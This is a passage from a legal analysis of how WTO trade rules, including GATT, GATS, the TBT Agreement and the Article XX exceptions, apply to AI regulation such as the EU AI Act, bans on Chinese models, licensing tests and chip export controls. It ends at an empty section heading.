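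Bans on the official use of Chinese models are much less open to legal challenge, because ministries are choosing what their own staff may use. GATT exempts goods that governments buy for their own use, and GATS has a similar exemption for services. The wording leaves a small gap, since both exemptions refer to products or services "purchased" and many of these models are free. Still, it would be strange if a ministry could refuse to buy a model but had to let its staff download it for free.

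Members of the separate Agreement on Government Procurement have promised one another equal treatment in listed purchases. China applied to join in 2007 but was still not a member in 2025, so it has neither its duties nor its rights under the agreement.

### When most-favoured-nation claims arise

National treatment requires a domestic product to compare with the import. A country with no domestic AI developers can ban Chinese models without protecting a domestic industry. But if it admits American and French models, it treats China worse than other members, and China can complain under the most-favoured-nation rule.

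GATS expressly exempts purchases by government agencies from its most-favoured-nation rule. GATT is less clear, because its exemption in Article III:8(a) refers only to Article III, while its most-favoured-nation rule is in Article I. The exemption probably carries over, since Article I covers internal rules by referring to the "matters" in Article III:4. The WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* discusses imports for governmental use among the exceptions to Article I.

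METI points out that a neutral rule can also breach the most-favoured-nation duty. The EU's exemption for indigenous seal hunts failed on this ground, because virtually all products from Greenland qualified and the vast majority from Canada and Norway did not.

The 10^25 threshold may be more vulnerable here than under national treatment, since the United States can compare its models with Chinese ones. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the American company xAI released Grok 3 a month later. They score almost the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index, at 139.3 for R1 and 138.7 for Grok 3. But Epoch estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for R1 and about 3.5 × 10^26 for Grok 3, nearly ninety times as many, so only the American model is over the threshold and presumed to pose a systemic risk.

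Several later Chinese models also stayed below the threshold, including Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking at about 4 × 10^24. The EU could reply that any developer can train efficiently, that the Commission can designate a Chinese model whatever its compute, and that at least one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, appears to have crossed the threshold at about 1.5 × 10^25.

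## The separate agreement on technical regulations and standards

The TBT Agreement, unlike GATT Article III:4, lets a rule burden imports more than domestic products if the extra burden comes only from a legitimate regulatory distinction. But a non-discriminatory rule that satisfies Article III can still violate the TBT Agreement if it is too trade-restrictive, departs from an international standard, or takes effect with too little notice. Complainants therefore usually bring claims under both agreements.

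### When an AI rule is a technical regulation

Most of these duties apply only to technical regulations. The Appellate Body set out the definition in disputes over asbestos (2001) and sardines (2002). The measure must apply to an identifiable product or group of products, lay down characteristics of that product, and be mandatory. Besides product characteristics, Annex 1 to the agreement covers "related processes and production methods", labels and packaging.

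The last condition excludes much of what governments have issued on AI. Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly produced ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The TBT Agreement leaves voluntary standards to a code of good practice. However, a measure that a government considers voluntary can still count as a technical regulation. American law let anyone sell tuna without a label but fixed the only terms on which a seller could describe it as "dolphin-safe", and in 2012 the Appellate Body treated that law as a technical regulation. A law that reserved the words "safe AI" for devices that pass a government's own test could well be treated the same way.

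Identifying the product is easier. The French asbestos decree did not name every product it covered, and the EU AI Act does not have to list every AI system if officials can tell which systems its definition covers.

The hard question is whether a rule lays down product characteristics. The Appellate Body remarked that a ban on raw asbestos fibres alone might not be a technical regulation, because it would not prescribe any product characteristics. France's decree qualified because it also covered products containing asbestos, in effect requiring cement sheets to be asbestos-free. A rule that a robot must log its decisions, or let a person stop it, clearly lays down product characteristics.

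Rules on training regulate production methods. In the seal case, the Appellate Body required a "sufficient nexus" between the production method and the product's characteristics. It overturned the panel's finding that the seal ban laid down product characteristics, and left open whether the ban dealt with a related production method. A rule on training data should pass the nexus test, but a rule on data workers' pay probably would not.

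In 2024, a panel took a broader view in a dispute between Malaysia and the EU over palm oil, accepting that being "renewable" could be a characteristic of a biofuel. On that reasoning, being "high-risk" might be a characteristic of an AI product. Nobody appealed the panel's ruling, so the Appellate Body's stricter approach in the seal case still carries more weight.

### Which parts of the EU AI Act are covered

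Because the TBT Agreement covers only goods, a safety rule for a chatbot offered through an API falls under GATS, which has much less detailed rules on technical standards. WTO members discussed cooperation on "intangible digital products" in June 2023, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*, but the discussion did not extend the TBT Agreement's coverage.

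The AI Act covers both AI systems embedded in physical products and those that are not. The EU notified the whole draft to the TBT Committee, but it did not thereby concede that the whole Act is a technical regulation, since a government may notify more than it has to.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules on high-risk systems and added two bans.

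| Part of the Act | Original start | Start since the amendments | Within the TBT Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged | Only for goods, and doubtful where the ban concerns a use |
| Bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | Only for goods |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Mostly not, because developers supply much of this software online |
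| High-risk AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Yes |

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance. According to a Council working paper, no AI system counts as high-risk until the high-risk chapter applies. The part of the Act that best fits the TBT Agreement therefore does not bind anyone yet.

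Soprana argues that the Act meets all three parts of the definition, because it covers products that use AI, sets requirements for them based on risk, and is compulsory. That seems right for a medical scanner but is harder to accept for software that a company in another country runs on its own servers.

### Discrimination and the clove cigarette test

Article 2.1 applies both national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment to technical regulations. The leading case is *US – Clove Cigarettes* (2012).

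In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with a distinctive flavour such as clove or chocolate, because they attracted young smokers, but it exempted menthol. Nearly all the clove cigarettes on the American market came from Indonesia. American companies made most of the menthol cigarettes, which made up roughly a quarter of the market.

The Appellate Body used a two-step test:

1. Does the rule worsen the conditions of competition for imports, compared with like domestic products?
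2. If so, does that harm stem exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction? A panel looks at whether the government has designed and applied the distinction even-handedly.

Clove and menthol cigarettes were "like products", and the ban hurt imported clove cigarettes. On the second step, the Appellate Body observed that menthol, like clove, masks the harshness of tobacco, which makes flavoured cigarettes attractive to beginners. The United States replied that a menthol ban might send millions of smokers into withdrawal, strain the health system and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because the addictive substance is nicotine and ordinary cigarettes would have remained on sale.

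The United States lost because of its exemption, even though the panel had accepted the aim of reducing youth smoking. Exemptions in an AI rule could create the same problem.

Suppose most European lifts have conventional control software, while a Korean manufacturer's lifts rely on a trained model for emergency braking. The lifts compete, but only the Korean ones are subject to the AI Act's duties. The EU would say that the distinction is based on risk. In its notification of the draft Act, it cited the opacity of many algorithms, which makes it difficult to work out how they reach their results. That answer is reasonable as long as the Act does not exempt equally opaque systems made mostly in Europe.

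The 2026 amendments make that condition somewhat harder to assess. Under the new definition of a "safety component", an AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Council of the European Union's text excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as convenience, performance optimisation or user assistance. Two lift manufacturers could use very similar models and face different duties because they declared different purposes. A complainant would want to know which manufacturers benefit. The EU could answer that the definition is open to every manufacturer, and that a system nobody relies on for safety is less dangerous when it fails.

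The amendments also let the Commission lift particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law already gives equivalent protection. If the Commission did this for machinery but not for medical devices, a claim under Article 2.1 would usually fail, because machines and medical devices are not like products. A claim would be more likely to succeed if one company sold a powered exoskeleton as work equipment and another sold a nearly identical one as a medical device.

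Record-keeping requirements can also be a problem under the agreement. In a 2012 dispute over origin labels on meat, the Appellate Body faulted the United States for making producers record far more about each animal than the labels told consumers. The comparison with the AI Act is limited because its technical documentation is for regulators and assessors, who can use the detail. The comparison would be stronger if developers had to compile files that nobody read.

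### No more restrictive than necessary

Under Article 2.2, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not achieving it. This applies even to a rule that burdens everyone equally.

Panels weigh how far the rule contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade, and how serious the consequences would be if the aim were not met. They then usually compare the rule with an alternative. The complainant has to identify one that restricts trade less, contributes as much to the aim and is reasonably available. Indonesia's claim under Article 2.2 failed because Indonesia did not prove this. The necessity test in GATT's general exceptions is similar, but there the government has to make the case for its rule.

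The article names national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, health or safety, and the environment as legitimate objectives. The list is not exhaustive, which matters to the EU because the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and the article does not mention them.

China asked the EU to drop the power of market surveillance authorities to see an AI system's source code. The Act as adopted allows access only on a reasoned request, and only after tests and checks of the documentation have been exhausted or have proved insufficient. The rule therefore already includes the obvious milder alternative, testing the system from outside, which leaves the complainant with little to propose.

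Prohibitions look more open to challenge, since no rule restricts trade more than a ban does. Soprana found that the AI Act's prohibitions could conflict with both the TBT Agreement and GATS, but did not find a breach. That caution seems justified, because each government chooses how much protection it wants, and it is difficult to think of a milder rule that would protect people from social scoring equally well.

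The new ban on intimate images is better drafted in this respect. According to the Council of the European Union's compromise text of May 2026, it covers systems intended to produce the forbidden material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce it without reasonable and adequate safeguards. Developers can still build general image generators with working filters. The second part of the ban also resembles France's rule on cement sheets. When an image generator is installed in a phone or camera, the ban in effect prescribes a feature the product must have, so it is probably a technical regulation.

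### International standards

If a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed, Article 2.4 requires governments to use it as a basis for their technical regulations, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. The EU lost on this point in the sardines case, which Peru brought. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one European species, although an international food standard allowed other species to be sold under the name with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". The complainant has to show that the standard would be effective and appropriate, and Peru did so.

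The agreement does not list the organisations whose standards count, but it requires them to be open to all WTO members. The most likely source of AI standards is a joint committee of two global standards organisations, ISO and IEC. The committee had published 31 AI standards by August 2024 and was developing 36 more, according to *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (Azevedo, 2024). A year later, it had published 37 and was developing 47.

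Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing separate standards for the AI Act, though they adopt some ISO and IEC texts. Companies do not have to follow these European standards, but EU law presumes that systems following them meet the corresponding requirements.

If the EU's requirements depart from the ISO and IEC standards, a complainant may invoke Article 2.4. The EU would have a good reply on ISO/IEC 42001, perhaps the best known of these standards, because it covers how an organisation manages AI and does not set a safety level for any product. That reply would be weaker for a technical standard, such as one on testing how a model handles unusual inputs. The postponement to 2028 may weaken the EU's position because it gives the global committee more time to finish such standards before the product rules apply.

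Under Article 2.5, a technical regulation that accords with an international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant may rebut the presumption. In the dispute over Australia's plain packaging for tobacco, the panel required a close connection with the standard, so borrowing a few ideas from it is not enough. The presumption applies only to regulations that pursue an objective named in Article 2.2. The EU could therefore claim it for the AI Act's rules on health and safety, but probably not for those on fundamental rights.

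### Notification and time to adapt

Article 2.9 applies when a draft technical regulation may significantly affect trade and does not follow an international standard. The government must publish a notice, notify the other members through the WTO secretariat while there is still time to change the draft, supply copies on request, and allow reasonable time for comments. The EU notified the AI Act on 11 November 2021, about seven months after the Commission proposed it and more than two years before it became law.

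The United States skipped this step with its cigarette ban, which the panel found to be a separate breach. Article 2.12 also requires a "reasonable interval" between publication and entry into force, except in urgent cases, and the Appellate Body interpreted this as normally at least six months. The United States had given exporters only three months to adapt.

The EU's new bans may be vulnerable on this ground. The amending regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), and the bans applied from 2 December, a little over four months later (*Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS).

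The EU could rely on the exception for urgency, or argue that a longer wait would have defeated the purpose. The Council of the European Union's text refers to "an urgent need" for the prohibition because of the spread of "nudification" apps. That is probably enough for sexual abuse imagery. A government that gave foreign manufacturers four months to redesign a household robot would have far more difficulty justifying the short wait.

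### Conformity assessment

Checking that a product meets the rules can cost an exporter more than meeting them. Article 5 of the TBT Agreement therefore covers "conformity assessment procedures", which include testing, inspection and certification. Foreign suppliers must get access on terms no less favourable than domestic suppliers in a comparable situation. The procedures may not be stricter than necessary to give adequate confidence that the product meets the rules. Article 5 also sets duties on speed, the order in which officials handle applications, confidentiality and fees.

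The AI Act has two main routes for assessing AI systems. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system. AI in a regulated product goes through the procedure that already exists for that product, often with a "notified body", an independent organisation that an EU government has designated to check products. China questioned these procedures in the TBT Committee, and the EU answered that providers would follow the assessments in existing product laws.

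A notified body normally has to be in the EU, unless the EU has an agreement with the body's home country. Under Article 6 of the TBT Agreement, governments are to accept foreign test results "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedures are equivalent to their own. This leaves governments a lot of discretion, and a refusal to accept foreign results would be hard to challenge before anyone has experience of assessing AI.

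Delay is a better basis for a complaint. Suppose too few notified bodies are ready in 2028, and a German manufacturer of surgical robots gets its certificate in eight months while a Brazilian one waits sixteen. The Brazilian government has a plausible claim under Article 5 if the notified bodies put their existing European clients first, but not if the Brazilian company took eight months to supply missing documents.

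Unlike a toaster, an AI model can change after certification, which creates another difficulty. Azevedo lists regulating an adaptable technology among the challenges for the TBT framework. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as one. Without that allowance, a company that updates its scanner's model every month might have to recertify it each time, and a complainant could reasonably argue that the procedure is stricter than necessary.

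### Complaints about AI rules in the TBT Committee

AI rules have drawn few complaints in the committee so far. The best documented complaint about a general AI law is China's, about the EU's AI Act. In March 2022 China argued that the draft defined AI systems too broadly and asked the EU to remove authorities' power to see source code. The EU replied that the definition was technology-neutral, so that it would still fit future products, and drew on one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It said the power to see source code was conditional and struck a fair balance between safety and intellectual property.

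China raised the subject again in November 2022 and in 2023, asking about conformity assessment and whether the penalties were proportionate. The EU answered that it had modelled the penalties on existing laws such as its data protection regulation. The final Act defined AI more narrowly than the draft, which had included ordinary statistical methods. China may have influenced this, but European governments and companies had asked for the same change.

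Digital products in general attract more attention. By June 2025, members had notified more than 500 measures on them, on subjects from drones to medical software, and had raised about 50 concerns. That is roughly one concern for every ten notifications, compared with fewer than one for every sixty across all TBT notifications. The digital figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search and sorting by hand. Cybersecurity is a recurring subject. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists a concern China raised in June 2023 about the EU's security requirements for products with digital elements. In May 2026, China also objected at the WTO to a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU designate certain countries as security risks, according to Feng's *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*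 (2026).

The committee discussed 79 trade concerns at its 100th meeting, held from 10 to 13 November 2026. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) describes sessions on how countries develop standards, on interoperable data, on 3D printing and on links with customs procedures, but none on AI. A year earlier, the committee had planned a session on international AI standards, according to SUFE's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade*, a Shanghai university newsletter.

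The small number of complaints is weak evidence that exporters are satisfied. Governments often settle concerns bilaterally without publishing the outcome, and the committee's discussions rarely go into technical detail. Much of the AI that foreign companies sell in Europe is a service, which the committee does not cover. Exporters have also not yet had to put any product through the AI Act's high-risk rules, so objections based on experience of the cost, queues and paperwork are unlikely before 2028.

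## Safety as a justification, and what counts as disguised restriction

A government can keep an AI rule that breaches GATT if it can justify the rule under Article XX, the treaty's list of general exceptions. The rule must first fit one of ten listed aims, and the government must then apply it in a way that satisfies the article's opening words, which lawyers call the chapeau. The chapeau rules out "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and any "disguised restriction on international trade".

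A government that relies on an exception must prove that the exception applies, as GATT panels held in 1984 and 1989, according to the WTO's *Article XX General Exceptions*. Rangel, in *WTO General Exceptions*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counted two successes in 48 attempts. But in several of the best-known failures, the Appellate Body accepted the government's aim and objected only to an exemption or to uneven application, which a government can correct.

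### The listed aims

Three of the ten aims are relevant to AI safety, and each covers only measures that are "necessary" for it.

Paragraph (b) covers the protection of human, animal or plant life or health. It is the obvious choice for a rule about robots that injure people or models that help someone make a weapon. France's asbestos ban satisfied it. After rejecting Canada's discrimination claim, the Appellate Body also upheld the panel's finding that the ban was necessary to protect health.

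Paragraph (a) covers public morals, which panels define as "standards of right and wrong conduct" held by a community or nation. The EU would probably rely on it for the AI Act's ban on social scoring, which protects people's rights more than their health. Opinio Juris' *Morality Play at the WTO* (2013), a post on an international law blog, calls the standard very easy to satisfy. In the seal case, the panel found enough evidence of a moral concern in the EU law's text and the debates about it. ILAW Network's *Recognising the ILO Fundamental Labour Rights at the WTO* (2022) explains how members could formally declare that public morals include fundamental labour rights. That would help a country that wanted to refuse AI products built with forced labour.

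Paragraph (d) covers measures that secure compliance with domestic laws, such as laws against deceptive practices. The domestic law must itself be consistent with GATT. A customs check that enforces an AI law could therefore rely on paragraph (d) only if that law is even-handed.

GATS Article XIV, which covers services, has nearly the same opening words as GATT Article XX and a similar list of aims. It adds "public order" to public morals, for cases where there is a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. Its examples of domestic laws that a government may enforce include privacy and safety laws, neither of which appears in GATT's paragraph (d). Tribunals apply rulings on one article to the other, so a government defending a rule on API access would go through much the same two steps.

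### The ruling on US clean-energy tax credits

The United States failed at the first step in January 2026, in a dispute known as DS623. China had challenged tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act, a 2022 law that subsidised clean energy. A wind or solar project earned a base credit wherever its materials came from. It earned a bonus of 10 percentage points only if all its structural steel and iron, and a required share of its manufactured components, were American (Galbraith and Wu 2026, *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives*). That share started at 40 per cent and was to reach 55 per cent in 2027.

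The United States did not contest the breach of Article III:4. Zhou (2026), in *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk*, sets out the panel's reasoning. American and imported products were "like" because the bonus depended on origin alone, and imports received less favourable treatment because the bonus gave project owners a reason to buy American. As with Italy's cheap loans for tractors, it made no difference that nobody had to claim the bonus. (The panel also found breaches of the WTO agreements on subsidies and on investment measures.)

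The whole defence rested on public morals. The United States argued that China had come to dominate renewable energy through forced labour, theft, unfair competition and coercion, and that the bonus protected American morals by reducing reliance on China. The panel rejected this for several reasons:

- It accepted that norms against forced labour and theft are public morals, which China did not dispute. It did not accept the two broader norms. American competition law forbids much less than the conduct the United States complained about, and the United States had itself used subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, semiconductors and AI.
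- Neither the Act nor its regulations mentioned morals. Naidu (2026), in *Into the Void*, reports that the panel went through remarks by the commerce and treasury secretaries and by senators, and found that they spoke of energy security, supply chains and manufacturing.
- The bonus was a poor fit for a moral objection to China. A project built with Chinese steel kept its base credit, and up to 45 per cent of its components could be Chinese even under the strictest threshold. Yet steel from American allies with the same norms disqualified a project from the bonus.

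The panel concluded that the United States had not designed the bonus to protect public morals, so it did not examine necessity or the opening words. It recommended withdrawal by 1 October 2026, but the United States appealed in February. USTR (2026) called it "absurd" that the panel had questioned the American concern for fair competition.

Naidu quotes Todd Tucker of the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, who argues that health or conservation would have been a more plausible defence. Such a defence might have passed the first test. But the measure at issue was the bonus, so the United States would still have had to explain how using American steel in a wind turbine benefits health.

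An AI regulator should set out its safety reasons before anyone files a complaint. Colombia once defended a tariff as a measure against money laundering, but its decree did not mention money laundering, and the only supporting statements dated from after the complaint. The panel gave those statements little weight. A legislature that adopts an AI licensing requirement after a debate about catching up with foreign developers will have the same difficulty, even if its lawyers later cite safety.

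### The necessity test

A measure that pursues a listed aim must also be necessary for it. In *Korea – Beef*, the Appellate Body described a range of meanings from "indispensable" to "making a contribution to", and placed "necessary" much closer to "indispensable". Panels consider how important the aim is. Much as under the TBT Agreement, they also weigh the measure's contribution to its aim against its effect on trade, and then compare the measure with alternatives that the complainant proposes.

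Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres is the fullest example. Discarded tyres collect water where mosquitoes that spread dengue and malaria can breed, and they give off toxic smoke when they burn. Retreads wear out sooner than new tyres, so importing them produces waste faster. The WTO Appellate Body agreed that the ban's aim was vital and that its effect on trade was as severe as it could be. Because of that severity, the ban had to be capable of making a "material contribution" to the aim, not just a marginal one, even though Brazil wanted to reduce the risk as far as possible.

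The European Communities proposed several alternatives to Brazil's import ban. Landfill, stockpiling and incineration carried health risks of their own, and recycling was too expensive to deal with enough tyres. Better enforcement of Brazil's existing collection scheme was not a real alternative, because the scheme and the ban were parts of one policy and supported each other. The Appellate Body therefore upheld the finding that the ban was necessary.

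An alternative must let the government reach the level of protection it has chosen. It must also be reasonably available, which excludes measures with prohibitive costs or substantial technical difficulties. A poor country may therefore be able to defend a ban that a rich one could not, if the alternative is a testing laboratory the poor country cannot afford.

Korea failed the test. It argued that separate shops for imported beef stopped butchers from passing it off as the more expensive Korean kind, but it dealt with similar fraud in other foods through inspections and fines, and could have done so here. A 1990 GATT panel rejected Thailand's ban on foreign cigarettes because labelling rules and advertising bans could have reduced smoking without favouring Thai cigarettes.

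The complainant cannot win simply by proposing negotiations. The panel in *US – Gambling* thought that the United States should have consulted Antigua before banning its betting services, but the Appellate Body disagreed because nobody could know what consultations would produce. By the same reasoning, a government does not have to wait for an international agreement on AI safety before it adopts its own rule.

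### Proving necessity before the harm has happened

When France defended its asbestos ban, it could point to people asbestos had already killed. A government that fears an AI-assisted epidemic has no such victims, and the complainant will say it is restricting trade because of a guess.

WTO law lets each member choose its own level of protection. In *EC – Asbestos*, France had decided to stop the spread of asbestos-related disease altogether. The Appellate Body rejected Canada's proposed alternative, letting builders use asbestos under controls, because it would not have achieved that goal. The Appellate Body also held that a government need not quantify the risk and may rely in good faith on the views of a respected minority of scientists.

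In the tyres ruling, the Appellate Body recognised that the results of some measures, such as those against climate change, only become clear over time. It accepted that a government can prove a material contribution with projections, or with qualitative reasoning from hypotheses that it has tested and supported with evidence.

"Tested" is the demanding part. The panel in the tyres case checked each link in Brazil's reasoning: whether Brazilian companies could retread local tyres, whether the new tyres on sale were good enough to retread, and whether less waste would mean less disease. A government that licenses AI models because of biological weapons would need something like this:

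1. Some models give a novice substantial help that the novice could not easily get elsewhere. The best evidence would be a trial comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine.
2. The licensing test identifies those models reliably.
3. Refusing a licence keeps the help out of reach.

The third link may well be the weakest. If anyone can download the weights of an equally capable model, keeping one robot off the market achieves very little. The government would have to show that the licence is part of a wider policy that also covers downloads, as Brazil showed that its ban was part of a wider policy on waste.

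Precaution alone is not enough to justify a trade restriction. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health allows provisional measures when the scientific evidence is insufficient, as long as the government keeps looking for evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. Article XX has no such clause. In a 1998 ruling on the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef, the Appellate Body refused to let the precautionary principle override the food safety agreement's requirements. It also said that the uncertainty that always remains in science is not the kind of risk a government must assess. The agreement does not cover AI, but a panel would probably borrow the distinction between a theoretical worry and a risk that somebody has at least investigated. An AI regulator could strengthen its position by writing a review date into the law.

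A government's freedom to choose its level of protection is also limited, because adjudicators can infer the level it actually chose from its measures. Korea said it wanted to eliminate beef fraud, but the Appellate Body inferred from Korea's own measures that it wanted only to reduce fraud considerably. Adjudicators could draw the same inference about a government that claims to tolerate no risk from AI but lets some models onto the market unchecked.

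### The opening words of Article XX

The drafters added the opening words because they expected abuse. In 1946 the Netherlands and the Belgium–Luxembourg union complained that countries often misused health measures for "indirect protection", and asked for a clause prohibiting it.

This sounds like the phrase "so as to afford protection" in Article III:1, but that phrase helps a panel decide whether there is a breach, and it concerns domestic producers and their foreign competitors. The opening words apply only after the panel has found a breach and a legitimate aim. They concern the reason for treating some countries differently, and a measure can fail even if it does nothing for domestic producers, for example when it favours one foreign country over another.

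A measure may help domestic companies without being a disguised restriction on trade. The panel in *EC – Asbestos* observed that banning a product naturally benefits the manufacturers of substitutes, and that this does not by itself make the ban protectionist.

"Disguised restriction" has never had a very precise meaning. In 1982, a GATT panel thought that an American ban on Canadian tuna was not disguised because the United States had announced it publicly. Canada objected that an announcement could hardly be enough, and the Appellate Body has since agreed in substance. In *US – Gasoline* (1996), it held that the phrase is not limited to concealed measures and can include arbitrary discrimination under the guise of a listed aim. A protectionist exemption can therefore be a disguised restriction even if it is published. In practice, most cases depend on whether the discrimination was arbitrary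 or unjustifiable.

### What failed the opening words

*US – Gasoline* was the first appeal under the WTO. American clean-air rules required gasoline to stay as clean as it had been in 1990. Domestic refiners could measure themselves against their own 1990 gasoline, while most importers had to meet a fixed average. A domestic refiner whose gasoline had been dirty in 1990 could therefore keep selling fuel that an importer could not. The Appellate Body accepted conserving clean air as an aim under paragraph (g), which covers exhaustible natural resources, but rejected both American explanations for the discrimination. The United States said it could not verify foreign refiners' data, but it had hardly tried to arrange this with Venezuela and Brazil, which brought the case. It also said the fixed average would cost domestic refiners too much, but it had not considered the cost to foreign ones.

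In *US – Shrimp* (1998), the United States refused shrimp from countries that did not require trawlers to let sea turtles escape from their nets. Conserving turtles was a legitimate aim, but the United States also refused shrimp caught with the right equipment if it came from an uncertified country, which the Appellate Body found hard to reconcile with that aim. It had also negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the Asian countries that complained. The United States then revised the scheme to accept foreign programmes that were comparably effective and tried to negotiate with the complainants, and in 2001 the Appellate Body found the new version justified. An AI regulator in the same position should assess the particular model and accept a foreign test that works as well as its own.

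Brazil's tyre ban passed the necessity test but failed here. Brazil exempted retreads from its partners in Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, after a Mercosur tribunal had ruled against the ban. Brazilian courts had also let local companies import used tyres to retread. The panel thought the exemption would be unjustifiable only if enough tyres came in under it to undermine the ban. The Appellate Body reversed this and looked at the reason for the discrimination instead. It accepted that obeying a tribunal is not capricious, but found that this reason was unrelated to the ban's health aim and that letting more tyres in worked against that aim, "to however small a degree". The effects of an exemption can be relevant, but a small volume of trade does not justify discrimination whose reason is unrelated to the measure's aim.

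The EU's ban on seal products was necessary to protect public morals, according to the WTO's case summary, *EC* (2021), but it failed because of its exemption for products from Inuit and other indigenous hunts. *Sealing the Deal*, a note from the American Society of International Law, gives three reasons. The EU had not tried to improve animal welfare in indigenous hunts, although the suffering of seals was the reason for the ban. The exemption was worded loosely enough to admit products from hunts that were really commercial. And the EU could have done more to help Canadian Inuit use it. Protecting Inuit communities is a respectable aim, but it differs from the one the EU used to justify the ban.

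The United States lost its defence in *US – Gambling* in a similar way. The Appellate Body accepted that the US betting laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order. But another federal law appeared to allow domestic companies to take remote bets on horse races, and the United States could not show that its prohibitions applied to those companies as well.

None of these rulings required a government to accept more pollution, turtle deaths or gambling. The EU and Brazil both responded by making their rules stricter. After the seal ruling, the EU abolished one exemption and tightened the one for indigenous communities, and Brazil extended its ban to tyres from Mercosur countries.

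### A licence that exempts national champions

Suppose a country bans the sale of any household robot whose AI model lacks a deployment licence. To get a licence, the model must pass a test of whether it would help a novice make a biological weapon. The law exempts models from two named domestic companies, which the government regards as national champions. Their models run in 70 per cent of the robots sold.

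The licence is an internal measure under Article III:4. Every foreign robot needs the test and most domestic ones do not, so imports as a group receive less favourable treatment. The government then has to rely on Article XX(b). Different facts would help or harm it at each stage:

| Stage | Facts that would help save the licence | Facts that would help sink it |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | The law names the danger, and expert reports on it came first | Ministers told parliament that the licence would give domestic developers a head start |
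| Contribution | Trials show that the test picks out models that really help novices | The test measures general ability, or equally dangerous models are free to download |
| Alternatives | No foreign laboratory can yet run the test reliably | A competent foreign laboratory has run the same test, and the government ignores the result |
| Exemption | The champions have already passed the same test, and foreign developers can qualify in the same way | The champions are important to the economy |

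The licence could fail before the panel reaches the opening words. In the tyres case, the Appellate Body remarked that the panel there could have assessed the ban and its exemption together. A panel that did so here would find that the test screens at most 30 per cent of the robots sold. It would then have difficulty concluding that the licence makes a material contribution to preventing an epidemic, or that the country had chosen a very high level of protection.

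A panel that assesses the test on its own may well find it necessary, and the case then depends on why the champions are exempt. Most of the likely reasons fail. The champions' importance to the economy has nothing to do with biological weapons. A contract or court order that obliges the government to exempt them is no better a justification than Brazil's tribunal ruling. If the champions sold only 3 per cent of robots instead of 70, the exemption would do less damage, but the reason for it would be just as bad. If the government says that the champions' models are too weak to be dangerous, it should exempt all weak models, whoever made them, and let foreign developers prove that theirs are weak too.

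A better reason is that the government has already tested the champions' models in its own secure laboratory and sees no need to repeat the tests. This is at least connected with the aim of safety. The panel would want to see the results, and would ask whether a foreign developer could have used the laboratory on the same terms. If only domestic companies could, the government would be in much the same position as the United States in the gasoline case, and would have to show that it had seriously tried to arrange equivalent access for foreign developers.

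The government might also argue that the same conditions do not prevail in the countries concerned, because it can inspect a domestic developer's records and order it to withdraw a model, while a foreign developer is beyond its reach. This has some force for a model that changes after it goes on sale. But it supports a requirement that foreign developers appoint a local representative and open their records, and does not explain why the champions should skip the test. (If the government said that the champions were exempt because they supply the army, it would be relying on the security exception, which has different rules.)

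The exemption for a named company will very probably make the licence fail under trade law, and the government's simplest remedy is to delete the exemption. The test would then apply to every robot on the same terms. A foreign government could still complain that its developers fail more often, but it would have to show that this results from the rule and not from the models. Even if it succeeded, the defence under Article XX(b) would be far stronger, because the licensing government would not have to justify favouring one company.

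## Why export controls on chips and models fall under different rules

GATT Article III does not apply when a government stops its own chips from leaving the country, so a complaint about an export control has to rest mainly on Article XI:1 and Article I.

### Why Article III does not cover exports

Article III:4 gives national treatment to products imported into a member's territory, covering matters such as their "internal sale" there. When the United States refuses to let Nvidia sell a chip to a company in Shanghai, the sale is not internal and the chip is not an import competing with American goods. Article III does not prohibit treating the Chinese company worse than an American company that wants the same chip, because it protects products rather than their buyers.

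Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a chip may enter the United States as an import before the control stops it from leaving. This makes no difference, because the control restricts only sales abroad and applies equally to chips made in Arizona.

An export control can still help some domestic companies. If Chinese companies cannot bid for American chips, American data centres may get them sooner or more cheaply. But domestic chip makers lose customers, whereas Article III is meant to stop rules that shelter domestic producers from imports.

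### The rules that do apply

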